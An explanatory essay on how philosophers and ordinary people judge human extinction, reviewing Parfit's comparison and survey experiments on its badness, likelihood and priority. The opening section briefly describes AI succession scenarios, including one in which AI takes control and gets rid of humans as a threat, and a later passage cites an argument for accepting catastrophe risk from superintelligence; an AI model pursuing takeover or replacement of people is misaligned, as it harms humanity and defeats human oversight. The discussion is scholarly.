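# How ordinary people judge human extinction by infertility, by catastrophe and by replacement

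## Ways humanity could end and the terms used to compare them

Human extinction is the end of the human species, whatever the cause, leaving no human survivors or descendants. For most of Western history, hardly anyone thought it possible. Torres (2025) gives two reasons for this in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*. Christians expected the end of the world to lead to eternal life, and most people pictured nature as a Great Chain of Being, a complete order from which no species could disappear. Both beliefs weakened in the nineteenth century. Philosophers have studied the ethics of extinction steadily for only about twenty years, and in 2019 psychologists published the first experiments on how the public judges it.

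### Three endings

In one scenario for human extinction, an asteroid strike or a nuclear war kills everyone within a day. In another, everyone alive becomes infertile, and the last person dies of old age about a century later. In a third, AI systems take over more and more of the work, research and decisions while each human generation is smaller than the one before, until civilization carries on without people. A future in which AI systems replace humanity as the main bearers of civilization is called an AI succession. An AI succession that happens over generations and without mass killing is called a gradual replacement.

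Humanity could end through a catastrophe that kills everyone within a day, through infertility over a century, or through AI succession, in which AI replaces humans. The first two lead to the same outcome, a world with no humans and no successors, so any difference between them lies in how humanity ends. AI succession also leaves no humans, but it leaves AI that plans, builds and perhaps feels.

The plainest difference is in the number of early deaths, since a one-day catastrophe would cut short about eight billion lives, while infertility need not shorten any. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2024) emphasizes this in his lecture *The Afterlife*, where he discusses P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, set in a world with no recorded birth for more than twenty-five years. He points out that everyone now living will die before long anyway, and nobody treats that as a global emergency. The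 infertile world differs only in that no one comes afterwards. Scheffler nevertheless expects that people there would sink into apathy and despair and lose confidence in the point of much that they do, from cancer research to, possibly, reading novels. He argues that they would not just be worrying about having nobody to nurse them in old age, because the prospect would still strike them as a catastrophe even if they had caregiver robots.

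Scheffler admits that this is speculation. Researchers can partly check it by asking people, but reading two lines about universal infertility is different from living through it. Infertility still harms living people, because it denies children to those who want them. Replacing mass death with infertility therefore greatly reduces the harm to living people but does not eliminate it.

Endings differ in whether people consent to them. An asteroid impact or a virus that sterilizes everyone would be imposed on people, but the virus's effect on human numbers would be the same if people everywhere freely decided against having children. Human numbers could also dwindle alongside AI systems, either by choice or by imposition. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, distinguishes two versions of replacement by AI. In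 "Conquerors", AI takes control and gets rid of humans as a threat or a waste of resources. In "Descendants", humans get a "graceful exit" and view the AIs as proud parents view a child smarter than themselves. Conn writes that the AIs replace humans while "making us view them as our worthy descendants", which leaves it unclear how far the approval is people's own.

Speed matters mostly because it determines what people have time to do. In a one-day catastrophe, they have hours at most. With universal infertility, they have decades to grieve and to look for a cure. A replacement spread over generations might happen without any one generation finding a moment to object.

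Whether AI succession counts as extinction depends on what "humanity" means. On the biological definition it does, once the last person has died. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, explains why this definition leaves some philosophers dissatisfied. If a virus stripped everyone of the power to reason, *Homo sapiens* would survive without complex language, art or science, but many people would say that humanity had not survived. If so, they value a set of abilities that a machine might also have. Nick Bostrom accordingly defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord would include any new kind of moral agent that humans give rise to. Finneron-Burns, by contrast, defines humanity as requiring human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so she considers a world of brilliant machines without people no better than extinction. She argues that bodies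 matter because of kinship. It may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos who does the science, but it can matter to human beings that their own kind does it. Torres warns that, because of this ambiguity, two people can both say they oppose human extinction while one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would welcome its replacement by something superior.

### Going extinct and being extinct

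Going extinct is a process that happens to people, and being extinct is the state that follows, when no people are left. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead, since a person can dread the pain of dying but be calm about no longer existing. Two people may both say it would be bad if a pandemic wiped out humanity, but for different reasons. In Torres's account, one is thinking only of the suffering and the billions of early deaths, while the other is thinking also, or mainly, of all the people who would now never live.

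On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only insofar as the process of going extinct is bad. The best support for this view is that harm needs a victim. Once the last person has died, nobody is left to miss anything, and someone who never exists loses nothing. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion about why extinction would be wrong. She argues from contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong and accepts two, that existing people would suffer pain or death and that they would suffer psychological trauma. She rejects the other two, that millions of people would never be born and that rational life and civilization would be lost.

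If everyone freely and contentedly stopped having children, an equivalence theorist would find nothing bad in the result. Forced infertility would be bad on this view. Despair of the kind Scheffler describes would also count as bad, because living people suffer it during the process of going extinct. Horror at extinction by infertility therefore doesn't prove that someone cares about the empty world afterwards.

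On a further-loss view, being extinct is bad beyond the harm done to people alive as humanity ends, and perhaps far worse than that harm. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if the species lasts another ten million years, some sixty thousand times the number alive today. If those lives would be good, and if it is good for good lives to come about, then losing them all would be far worse than eight billion deaths. One can also believe in a further loss without counting future lives. The article *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business undone, and contrasts this with the idea that the misfortune lies in lost welfare.

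Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue. Their strongest argument is about suffering. The philosopher David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. An empty world would therefore have an advantage and no matching drawback. Other pro-extinctionists point to the damage people do to the rest of nature. These arguments don't commit anyone to killing, and Benatar recommends that people stop having children. Torres also applies the label to those who want a posthuman species to replace *Homo sapiens*. Many of them would reject the label because they think humanity would have continued in another form.

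AI succession divides the further-loss camp in a way that an empty world does not, because its members can disagree about what would be lost. If the loss is future happiness, conscious machines with happy lives could make up for it, and if it is unfinished science, capable machines could finish the work. But machines could not make up for the loss if what matters is the existence of human beings. Equivalence theorists don't need to settle this disagreement, because they judge the handover only by how it treats the people who live through it.

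### Parfit's comparison

Experimenters later took up a comparison from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asks the reader to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. He takes it as given that these are listed from best to worst, and asks which difference is greater. The first difference is between no catastrophe and near-extinction, a disaster that strikes most people but leaves enough of them for recovery. The second difference is between near-extinction and extinction.

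Measured by deaths alone, the first difference is far larger, at about 7.9 billion deaths with today's population, against 80 million for the second. Parfit still judges the second difference "very much greater" because of how long civilization could last. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were compressed into a single day, he writes, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. (Ten thousand years out of a billion would take up a little under nine tenths of a second.) The war without survivors would end this history, which the war with survivors would interrupt.

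He expects two groups who agree on little else to share his view. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total of happiness, would say that extinction vastly reduces the happiness there could have been. Other people think the sum of happiness has little value and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress toward a just world community. They think the highest achievements are still to come. Both arguments assume that the survivors would recover. If 80 million people on a ruined planet never rebuilt anything, much of the second difference would disappear. Both arguments also assume that the future would be worth having, which pro-extinctionists dispute.

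Parfit wrote that most people believe the first difference is greater. He stated this as fact, without survey evidence, and later writers treated it as a prediction. It went untested until Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public to make a version of the comparison and found that most did judge the first difference greater. A single question can't show why someone gives this answer. They may hold an equivalence view, may never have thought about the far future, may doubt that so few survivors could recover, or may expect the centuries ahead to be grim.

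### Judgments about imagined cases

In a vignette experiment, people read a short description of an imagined situation (a vignette) and answer questions about it. The researchers write several versions that differ in some chosen detail and randomly assign participants to read one of them. With enough participants, the groups will be much alike in age, temperament and politics, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the altered detail is the likely cause. Schubert and colleagues, for instance, had some participants read about a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 or 100 percent of the world's population (the control condition). Others read that the same percentages immediately lose the ability to have children (the sterilization condition). Both groups answered the same questions.

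When adapting Parfit's text, the researchers replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations of its own. They left the type of catastrophe open, seeing no reason to specify it, and lowered the share of people killed from 99 to 80 percent to make recovery more believable. Even so, changing one detail of a scenario usually leads readers to imagine other changes. Someone who reads that everyone is sterile may think of a cure or frozen embryos, and so judge a future that the researchers never described.

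There is some evidence that the answers reflect more than a passing reaction to an odd question. Schubert and colleagues also gave the task to people who named reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction, as their most important cause. Most of them sided with Parfit without any prompting, so the answers do relate to the causes people prioritize. This evidence is limited, however, because the researchers found these participants through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and similar channels, and many had presumably already met Parfit's argument. The general public's attitudes seem less settled. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schubert suggests that small changes in wording may affect answers on this subject unusually strongly, partly because the questions are hard and most people have given them little thought.

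Majority opinion cannot settle what is right, and Parfit did not count it against his view that he believed most people disagreed with him. But philosophers cannot dismiss ordinary judgments, because they rely on them. Parfit says that he often argues by appeal to intuitions, and Scheffler rests a good deal on what he hopes will seem clear to his audience. If an argument assumes that people would find some outcome catastrophic, a survey that finds otherwise weakens the argument but does not show that the opposite conclusion is true. Schubert and colleagues caution against treating their participants' answers as well-considered views, since people often fail to think about the long-term consequences of extinction.

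## How bad people say human extinction is and how much they would do to prevent it

Most people say that human extinction would be bad. Schubert and colleagues began their 2019 research by asking 183 Americans whether it would be bad, and 143 of them (78 percent) said it would. The average answer was 5.61 on a scale from 1, "definitely not bad", to 7, "definitely bad". Participants also felt strongly about prevention, averaging 6.01 out of 7 for the need to prevent extinction and 5.69 for having a moral obligation to do so.

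The researchers also asked what the future would be like if humanity survived. On average, participants expected it to be roughly as good as the present. Those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants also tended to judge extinction worse if they were more optimistic in general (0.32) and, to a lesser extent, if they thought that the world gets better when a new happy person comes into existence (0.22). Taken separately, these three measures can account for about a quarter, a tenth and a twentieth of the variation in how bad participants judged extinction to be (the square of each correlation).

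People who expect a better future tend to judge extinction worse. This is hard to explain if they hold an equivalence view and care only about the deaths, not about how pleasant the following centuries would have been. But the correlation may not be causal, since people who are fond of humanity may both expect great things of it and hate the thought of losing it.

### People who do not call extinction bad

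Forty of the 183 participants did not call extinction bad. Since they had only two options, we can't tell whether they would welcome extinction or were indifferent or unsure. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, offered a third option, "neither good nor bad". Their five studies, three of them surveys, included 2,147 people in the United States and China. The group circulated the results as a working paper, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, in 2024, and *Scientific Reports* published the latest version in February 2026.

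| | US, July 2022 (185 people) | China, February 2023 (143 people) | US, March 2024 (251 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction in the next 100 years would be bad | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| Neither good nor bad | 24.9% | 21.0% | 27.1% |
| Good | 6.5% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Median estimate of its likelihood | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Median likelihood at which prevention should come first | 30% | 40% | – |

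Only a small minority in every sample would welcome extinction. If the forty people in the 2019 study had split the way the Americans in 2022 did, about eight would have called extinction good and the rest would have called it neither good nor bad.

The neutral answer is harder to interpret. An equivalence theorist could call a painless extinction neutral, but most of Coleman's participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, which is plainly bad on an equivalence view. Some may have expected a grim future and thought humanity would lose little, which would fit the 0.51 correlation. Others may have thought of the benefit to wildlife, or felt that nothing is good or bad once nobody is left to care.

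Some neutral answers were also not very firm. In the 2024 survey, 66.1 percent chose "bad", but on the next question 73.7 percent rated extinction above the middle of a scale from "not bad at all" to "extremely bad", so at least 19 people declined to call extinction bad and then rated it as fairly bad. *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute project that runs until 2028, will use nationally representative surveys to study the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it.

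Participants most strongly endorsed three reasons why extinction would be bad: the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The first two concern the further loss. Participants judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad.

### How likely people think extinction is, and how likely it would have to be

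The median American in both US surveys put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent. The averages were much higher, at 20.1 percent in 2022 and 15.4 percent in 2024, because a minority gave very high numbers. About three quarters of participants said 1 percent or more. In *public opinion about existential risk*, a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, the median was also 5 percent for the next 100 years.

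The figure is less solid than that agreement suggests. Two earlier online surveys described in the 2018 write-up used identical wording and had more than 200 people each, but the median chance of extinction within 50 years was 1 percent in one and 0.00001 percent in the other. The answer format also affects the estimates. When researchers asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, the median for extinction by 2100 was again 5 percent. When they later gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. Many people seem to mean something like "unlikely but possible" and to pick a number that sounds that way in the format offered.

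Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before governments and society should make preventing it their highest priority. The median American answer was 30 percent, six times the median estimate of the risk. Of the Americans, 71.4 percent set a threshold above their own estimate, so by their own answers extinction is not likely enough for preventing it to be the highest priority.

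Thirty percent is a high threshold if outcomes are judged by expected value, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. A 5 percent chance of eight billion deaths counts the same as 400 million certain deaths, even without counting future lives. Reducing the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Coleman and colleagues use expected value as their benchmark, though they note that other decision rules exist. But their threshold question leaves out how much of the risk anyone could remove and at what cost, which the calculation also requires. A person who thinks governments could do a great deal about poverty and very little about extinction can set a high threshold without making a mistake.

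The researchers had expected lower estimates of the risk in China, partly because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology. The Chinese median was higher, at 15 percent, and so was the Chinese threshold, at 40 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the shares calling extinction bad were almost identical. These results are weak evidence that the two publics agree, because the Chinese sample was small after the researchers excluded 59 of 202 people for failing an attention check, and a different company had recruited it. The Chinese participants also never ranked extinction against other issues, so the thresholds are the only evidence of their priorities.

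### Extinction among other priorities

Whether people put prevention first depends heavily on how researchers ask. In the 2022 US survey, 62.7 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, yet 71.4 percent of the same participants had set thresholds implying that it should not be. These shares total 134 percent, so at least a third of them contradicted themselves.

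The same people guessed that the world spends 2 percent of its income on reducing extinction risks and said it should spend 11 percent (both medians). These answers show that people want a large increase, but they are not realistic budgets, since 2 percent would be roughly two trillion dollars a year. Participants in the 2018 survey likewise rated the priority that government gives to preventing extinction at 2.5 out of 10 and said it should be 6.2. People could give all these answers without giving up anything else they wanted, such as more money for schools and hospitals.

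In the 2024 survey, participants had to choose. They put eight issues in order of importance, and extinction came sixth.

| Issue | Average place (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
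| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

Coleman and colleagues' conclusion that people regard extinction as one important issue among several describes the average better than it describes individuals. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, was 2.73 for extinction, the largest of the eight issues. An even spread across all eight places would have given 2.29, so the answers bunched towards the ends, with many people placing extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

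Studies that ask people to weigh extinction prevention against other causes give conflicting results. Schubert and colleagues asked whether work to reduce extinction risk is more or less important to fund than other areas of government such as education, health care and social security. The average answer was 5.43 on a scale where 4 meant equally important, so participants leaned towards funding extinction prevention. In two experiments, Coleman and colleagues asked people to divide limited resources between extinction prevention and each of five other issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour extinction prevention). Participants who had received no intervention favoured extinction prevention on average in January 2023 (+0.54) but favoured the other issues in March 2023 (−0.68).

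Both groups were Americans recruited through the same website, and a change in public opinion over two months is unlikely to explain the difference. The order of the questions may have mattered. Participants in January had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, while those in March had just estimated how likely extinction was. Thinking about the size of a disaster may make people more willing to prevent it, and thinking about its probability may make them less willing, though neither experiment tested this.

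### Attempts to change people's priorities

The researchers ran those two experiments mainly to test whether reasoning about the stakes would change people's priorities. The January experiment had 1,000 participants. Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. They then answered the same question about a risk to all of humanity. The researchers expected the contrast to make people notice how much larger the second disaster is and lower their thresholds accordingly.

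The median threshold for extinction was 9.5 percent among people who had considered the city first and 20 percent among those who had not. People who had considered the city first were also less likely to give a threshold above their own estimate of the risk (62.7 percent against 75.1 percent). But the two groups' priorities hardly differed, averaging +0.64 and +0.54, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues take this as some evidence that people do not set their priorities by comparing the likelihood of extinction with a threshold.

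The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the exercise changed the implied verdict of only about 12 people in 100. Even if each of them had moved a full point towards extinction prevention, the average would have risen by 0.12, which is close to the 0.10 the researchers observed and too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. People may also have changed their numbers without changing their views, since anyone who has just said 20 percent for a city can see that a consistent answer for the whole world would be lower.

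In the March experiment, with 568 participants, one group completed 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. They learned to estimate the probability and size of a harm and multiply the two. In one example, preparations for an unlikely volcanic eruption were worth paying for because the eruption could kill thousands of people. Most learned the method, with 85.4 percent getting at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told the group to apply it to the questions about extinction.

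Priorities were nearly the same with the training (−0.69) as without it (−0.68), and so were thresholds, at 20 and 22 percent. But trained participants estimated the likelihood of extinction at 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among the others. A larger share of trained participants therefore set a threshold above their estimate (77.0 percent, compared with 60.9 percent of the others), which was the opposite of the intended effect. Practice with probabilities may have made people more careful about naming high ones. Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the method to extinction, or that they were already reasoning roughly this way.

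They also suggest that priorities may be "relatively fixed". The 1.22-point gap between the two untrained groups, about twelve times the difference that the city exercise made, is evidence against this. Priorities seem to change with how researchers ask the question, even though these two lessons in reasoning did not change them.

A live audience was somewhat easier to persuade, at least about AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. These people had chosen to attend,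 there was no comparison group, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. They also only had to call the risk a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which is much easier to agree to than putting it ahead of healthcare.

### Why people do not put extinction first

Fatalism is not the main reason. In the 2022 US survey, 92.4 percent said that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. In the March 2023 experiment, 66.9 percent leaned towards agreeing with the stronger claim that society could reduce the risk meaningfully this century. Participants in the 2024 survey thought governments could do the most (5.78 out of 7) and ordinary citizens the least (3.04). People may still doubt that anyone knows which measures would work, but Coleman and colleagues did not ask about that.

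The belief that extinction is unlikely explains only a little of why people don't give preventing it higher priority. If it were the main reason, people who consider extinction more likely would want the government to give prevention a much higher priority. In the 2018 survey, they wanted only a slightly higher priority, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.19, which account for 3 or 4 percent of the variation. Careless guesses about the likelihood of extinction would weaken any real correlation, so perceived likelihood may matter more than these figures suggest.

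Many people have not thought about the question. When the 2018 survey invited comments, 49 of the 395 participants volunteered that they rarely or never think about human extinction, and about 94 called the survey thought-provoking or similar. People who haven't thought about the question may make up answers on the spot, which would also explain why so many participants in 2022 contradicted themselves.

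People may also give priority to those who are suffering now. Poverty and problems with healthcare, the top issues in the 2024 ranking, harm people every day. Similarly, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that the 10,800 participants in their three experiments were much more concerned about AI's immediate risks than its existential ones. But concern for living people does not by itself justify ranking extinction low, because an extinction this century would kill billions of them or their children. A person who ranks it low while believing in a 5 percent risk must also give certain harms extra weight over possible ones, or doubt that more spending would achieve much. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously examine how much concern for people alive today affects the rankings.

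## Whether extinction is judged far worse than near-extinction

Parfit's comparison helps show whether people who call extinction bad are thinking only of the deaths or also see a further loss. People who count only deaths should judge the first difference greater, while those who care mainly about the lost future should judge the second greater. Schubert and colleagues put the comparison to 1,251 British people (Study 2a), 855 Americans (Study 2b) and 196 University of Oxford students (Study 2c).

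### How the experiments worked

The British participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the task, and 257 people got the control condition. They read about three outcomes:

- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100 percent of the world's population.

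The 257 people then ranked the outcomes from best to worst, and 213 of them (82.9 percent) gave the expected ranking, with no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers showed these 213 the outcomes again and asked which difference was greater "in terms of badness", that between A and B or that between B and C. Anyone who chose the difference between B and C counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. The other 44 people were not asked this question.

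People who don't find extinction uniquely bad may still care a great deal about the future. Suppose a person thinks that deaths are bad in proportion to their number, and scores the death of everyone alive as 100. The first difference then scores 80. The second difference scores 20 for the remaining deaths, plus the person's score for the loss of the future, so it is greater only if that loss scores more than 60. Someone could think that losing the future is as bad as four billion deaths (a score of about 50) and still judge the first difference greater. Participants could only choose one difference or the other, so their answers don't show how much they care about the future.

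Parfit's original wording had 99 percent dead in the middle outcome, so the loss of the future would have needed an even higher score, more than 98, for someone who adds up deaths in this way to agree with him. The change to 80 percent made it easier for such a person to agree, and it also made recovery more believable.

### Results with and without a prompt

Most people in the control condition judged the first difference greater, as Parfit had predicted. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking, in the control condition and three other versions. (In the fifth version, the sterilization condition, the catastrophe left people unable to have children.)

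| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23.5% (50 of 213) | 18.8% (27 of 144) | 36.9% (24 of 65) |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44.3% (98 of 221) | 34.6% (55 of 159) | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50.3% (97 of 193) | 39.5% (58 of 147) | – |
| Utopian future | 76.7% (165 of 215) | 66.9% (105 of 157) | 76.8% (63 of 82) |

The researchers registered their plans for the British and American studies in advance, which limits their freedom to pick flattering results afterwards. The two public samples show the same pattern, although the Americans were less likely than the British to find extinction uniquely bad in every version. Neither sample represents its country, since both consisted of people who sign up for online studies, their average age was about 37, and only 35 percent of the British participants were women.

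In the zebra version, the catastrophe kills 80 or 100 percent of the world's zebras. The researchers expected people to feel less for a dying zebra than for a dying human but still to care about losing the species. They chose zebras because losing them would affect humans very little, unlike losing pigs or dogs. The share of people who found extinction uniquely bad rose by 21 percentage points in Britain and 16 in the United States.

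Schubert and colleagues take this as evidence that the deaths of fellow humans dominate people's answers in the control condition. That is plausible, but the zebra and human cases also differ in other ways. Many people have learned from conservation campaigns to think of animals as species that might disappear, but hardly anyone has learned to think of humans that way. The survivors' prospects differ too. After 80 percent of their species dies, surviving zebras can go on grazing, but surviving humans may lose their hospitals, their power supply and much of their food. Participants who picture that misery have an extra reason to think near-extinction is terrible for humans.

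In the salience condition, participants read about the same human deaths as in the control condition, but the ranking instructions also included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences for humanity. Participants were told that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed many people and still have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. After reading this, half of the British participants and about two fifths of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad.

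In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a conference talk about the experiments, Schubert (2018) says that the reminder added no new information, only inferences that people in the control condition could have made themselves. They could have inferred from the control text that extinction leaves no future, but not that humanity could recover after losing 80 percent of its people. A participant who doubted that recovery was possible had a good reason to judge the first difference greater, and the reminder may have removed that doubt.

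In the utopia version, participants read about a very long future that is better than today "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. Humanity reaches this future if there is no catastrophe, and also after a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, once the population has recovered to its original size. If everyone dies, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". About three quarters of the British participants and two thirds of the Americans now found extinction uniquely bad.

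The researchers infer that the quality of the future matters to people, since the utopian text shifted opinion further than the reminder did, by 26 percentage points in Britain and 27 in the United States. But the utopian text also makes recovery certain instead of possible, and it mentions the loss of knowledge and culture. The experiment can't separate these effects, and no version described a long but ordinary future. Schubert calls the text "a very strong manipulation" and says that a weaker one might have persuaded fewer people.

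Even in the utopian version, 23 percent of the British participants and 33 percent of the Americans rejected Parfit's view and judged the first difference greater. Humanity reaches the same utopia with or without the 80 percent catastrophe, so the first difference consists almost entirely of the harm to the victims and to people living through the recovery. These participants apparently thought this harm outweighed the loss of a very long and happy future, unless they did not believe the story.

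Three of the article's chi-squared values for the British study don't match its own counts. A chi-squared value measures how far two groups' answers differ from what would be expected if the groups were alike, and a larger value is stronger evidence of a difference. For comparisons with the control condition, the article gives 8.82 for zebras, 29.90 for the reminder and 30.30 for utopia, but the counts give 20.1, 30.3 and 119.3. The printed values seem to come from other comparisons, since 8.82 is the American value for zebras, 29.90 is the British value for utopia against the reminder, and 30.30 is the correct value for the reminder. The mistakes don't affect the conclusions, because all three differences are far too large to be due to chance.

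### What the exclusion rule does to the percentages

The researchers asked only some participants about the two differences, because the question makes little sense to someone who thinks extinction would be better than near-extinction. The published percentages therefore describe only the participants who gave the expected ranking.

In the British control condition, 50 people found extinction uniquely bad, which is 23.5 percent of the 213 who answered the question but only 19.5 percent of all 257 participants. The gap between the two percentages is larger in the reminder version, where fewer people gave the expected ranking and answered the question (193 of 248). There, 97 people found extinction uniquely bad, which is half of those who answered but 39 percent of all participants, about the same as the 40 percent of all participants in the zebra version.

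Most people in the British control condition disagreed with Parfit, and that result does not depend on the exclusion rule. Even if all 44 excluded people had judged the second difference greater, as Parfit did, only 37 percent of the sample would have agreed with him. The Oxford result is less secure, because 34 of the 99 students in the control condition did not give the expected ranking. If all of them had agreed with Parfit, he would have had a majority of 59 percent. Under the exclusion rule, 36.9 percent of students agreed with Parfit, compared with 23.5 percent of the British public. When the percentages include everyone, the figures are 24.2 and 19.5 percent, and the gap shrinks from 13 points to 5.

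When an audience member asked about people who gave other rankings, Schubert replied that online studies always produce some answers that are hard to understand, and that he would not read too much into them. Carelessness probably accounts for many of these rankings, but it can't easily explain the Oxford results. In the control condition, 34 of 99 students gave an unexpected ranking, compared with 15 of 97 in the utopian version. Students were assigned to the two versions at random, so each should have had about as many careless students. Some students may have thought it would be better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to live on in the ruins, and the promise of recovery would have removed that reason. If so, the exclusion rule removed some people with a real opinion about extinction.

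### Committed and reflective people

In Study 3, Schubert and colleagues gave the control and utopian versions to people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the control version, 24 (85.7 percent) found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt. In the utopian version, 35 of 37 (94.6 percent) did. The difference could easily be due to chance, but samples this small could detect only a large effect.

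The researchers suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing it. People could also come to this judgment after joining a community that works on extinction risk and learning Parfit's argument there. The researchers could have helped to test this with the 196 people they recruited from effective altruism and existential risk circles, but they included only the 83 who put existential risk first, 12 of whom then failed an attention check. Many of the other 113 had probably met the same arguments and chosen other causes. If most of them also found extinction uniquely bad, the judgment would have more to do with exposure to the argument than with choice of cause.

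Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023), in *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, found a similar link among ordinary Americans with a wider range of views. Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the lives of people in the distant future is a key moral priority. Over six studies with 4,878 participants, the researchers developed a seven-item questionnaire that measures how far people agree with this view, including whether they think people can push the distant future in a better direction. People who scored higher took a more negative view of extinction, and the questionnaire could distinguish self-described longtermists from other people. Some people without any special commitment therefore seem to have the future in mind already. The link is partly a result of what the questionnaire measures, because people who agree that future generations need protecting are likely to call their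 loss bad. The researchers also asked only whether extinction would be bad, good or neutral, not whether it would be far worse than near-extinction.

Schubert and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an answer that springs to mind but is wrong. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In both the British and American samples, people with higher scores were more likely to agree with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad.

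The effect is small. The article prints an odds ratio of 1.6 for the British sample, but this is probably a misprint for 1.16, the value that follows from the coefficient beside it (0.15). At 1.16, each extra point on the test would multiply the odds of finding extinction uniquely bad by 1.16, which would raise a 20 percent chance to about 22.5 percent. The odds ratio for the American sample is 1.2.

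The researchers say this link could mean that deliberation leads people to find extinction uniquely bad and that intuition leads them to the opposite conclusion. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, goes further and writes that most people do not share Parfit's view "until they are forced to go beyond their gut feeling". But the researchers neither made anyone think for longer nor compared quick answers with slow ones. They also calculated the link across all five versions together, two of which add information about the long term. People who do well on the test may simply read more carefully and so take in more of the reminder or the utopian text. A link within the control condition alone would be better evidence that reflective people think of the future unprompted.

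### Neglect or suggestion

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and often fail to consider the long-term consequences of extinction. If this is right, the answers people give after a reminder are closer to their considered views than those they give without one.

A critic can reply that the prompts are leading. The reminder puts the words "the long-term consequences" in bold and mentions only considerations that favour the second difference. Participants can guess which answer the researchers want, and those with no firm opinion may give it. The unprompted answer would then reflect people's real attitude, and the reminder would show only that they don't strongly resist an argument for the other side.

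The dispute has practical consequences. Schubert and colleagues write that if extinction is uniquely bad, society should invest much more in preventing it and make technology policy more cautious. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to build AI far more capable than people. He takes a person-affecting stance, judging the choice by what it does for people who already exist, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting on that basis. A public that cared only about the living would have some reason to agree with him. But people can judge the first difference greater without caring only about the living, since they may still regard the loss of the future as equal to billions of deaths.

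The two readings predict different results in experiments that nobody seems to have run:

| Change to the experiment | If people neglect the future | If the prompts suggest the answer |
|---|---|---|
| More time to think, with no mention of the future | More people find extinction uniquely bad | Little change |
| An equally one-sided reminder of the victims' suffering, added to the reminder of the long term | Little change, because people already have the victims in mind | Answers move back towards the control result |
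| The plain question again a month after the reminder | Much of the effect remains | The effect mostly disappears |

An audience member asked whether the team had considered a version that stressed suffering, and Schubert said they had not. Researchers would learn little by simply adding such a reminder to the control condition. Only about a fifth of people in that condition find extinction uniquely bad, so the share could not fall far, whichever reading is right.

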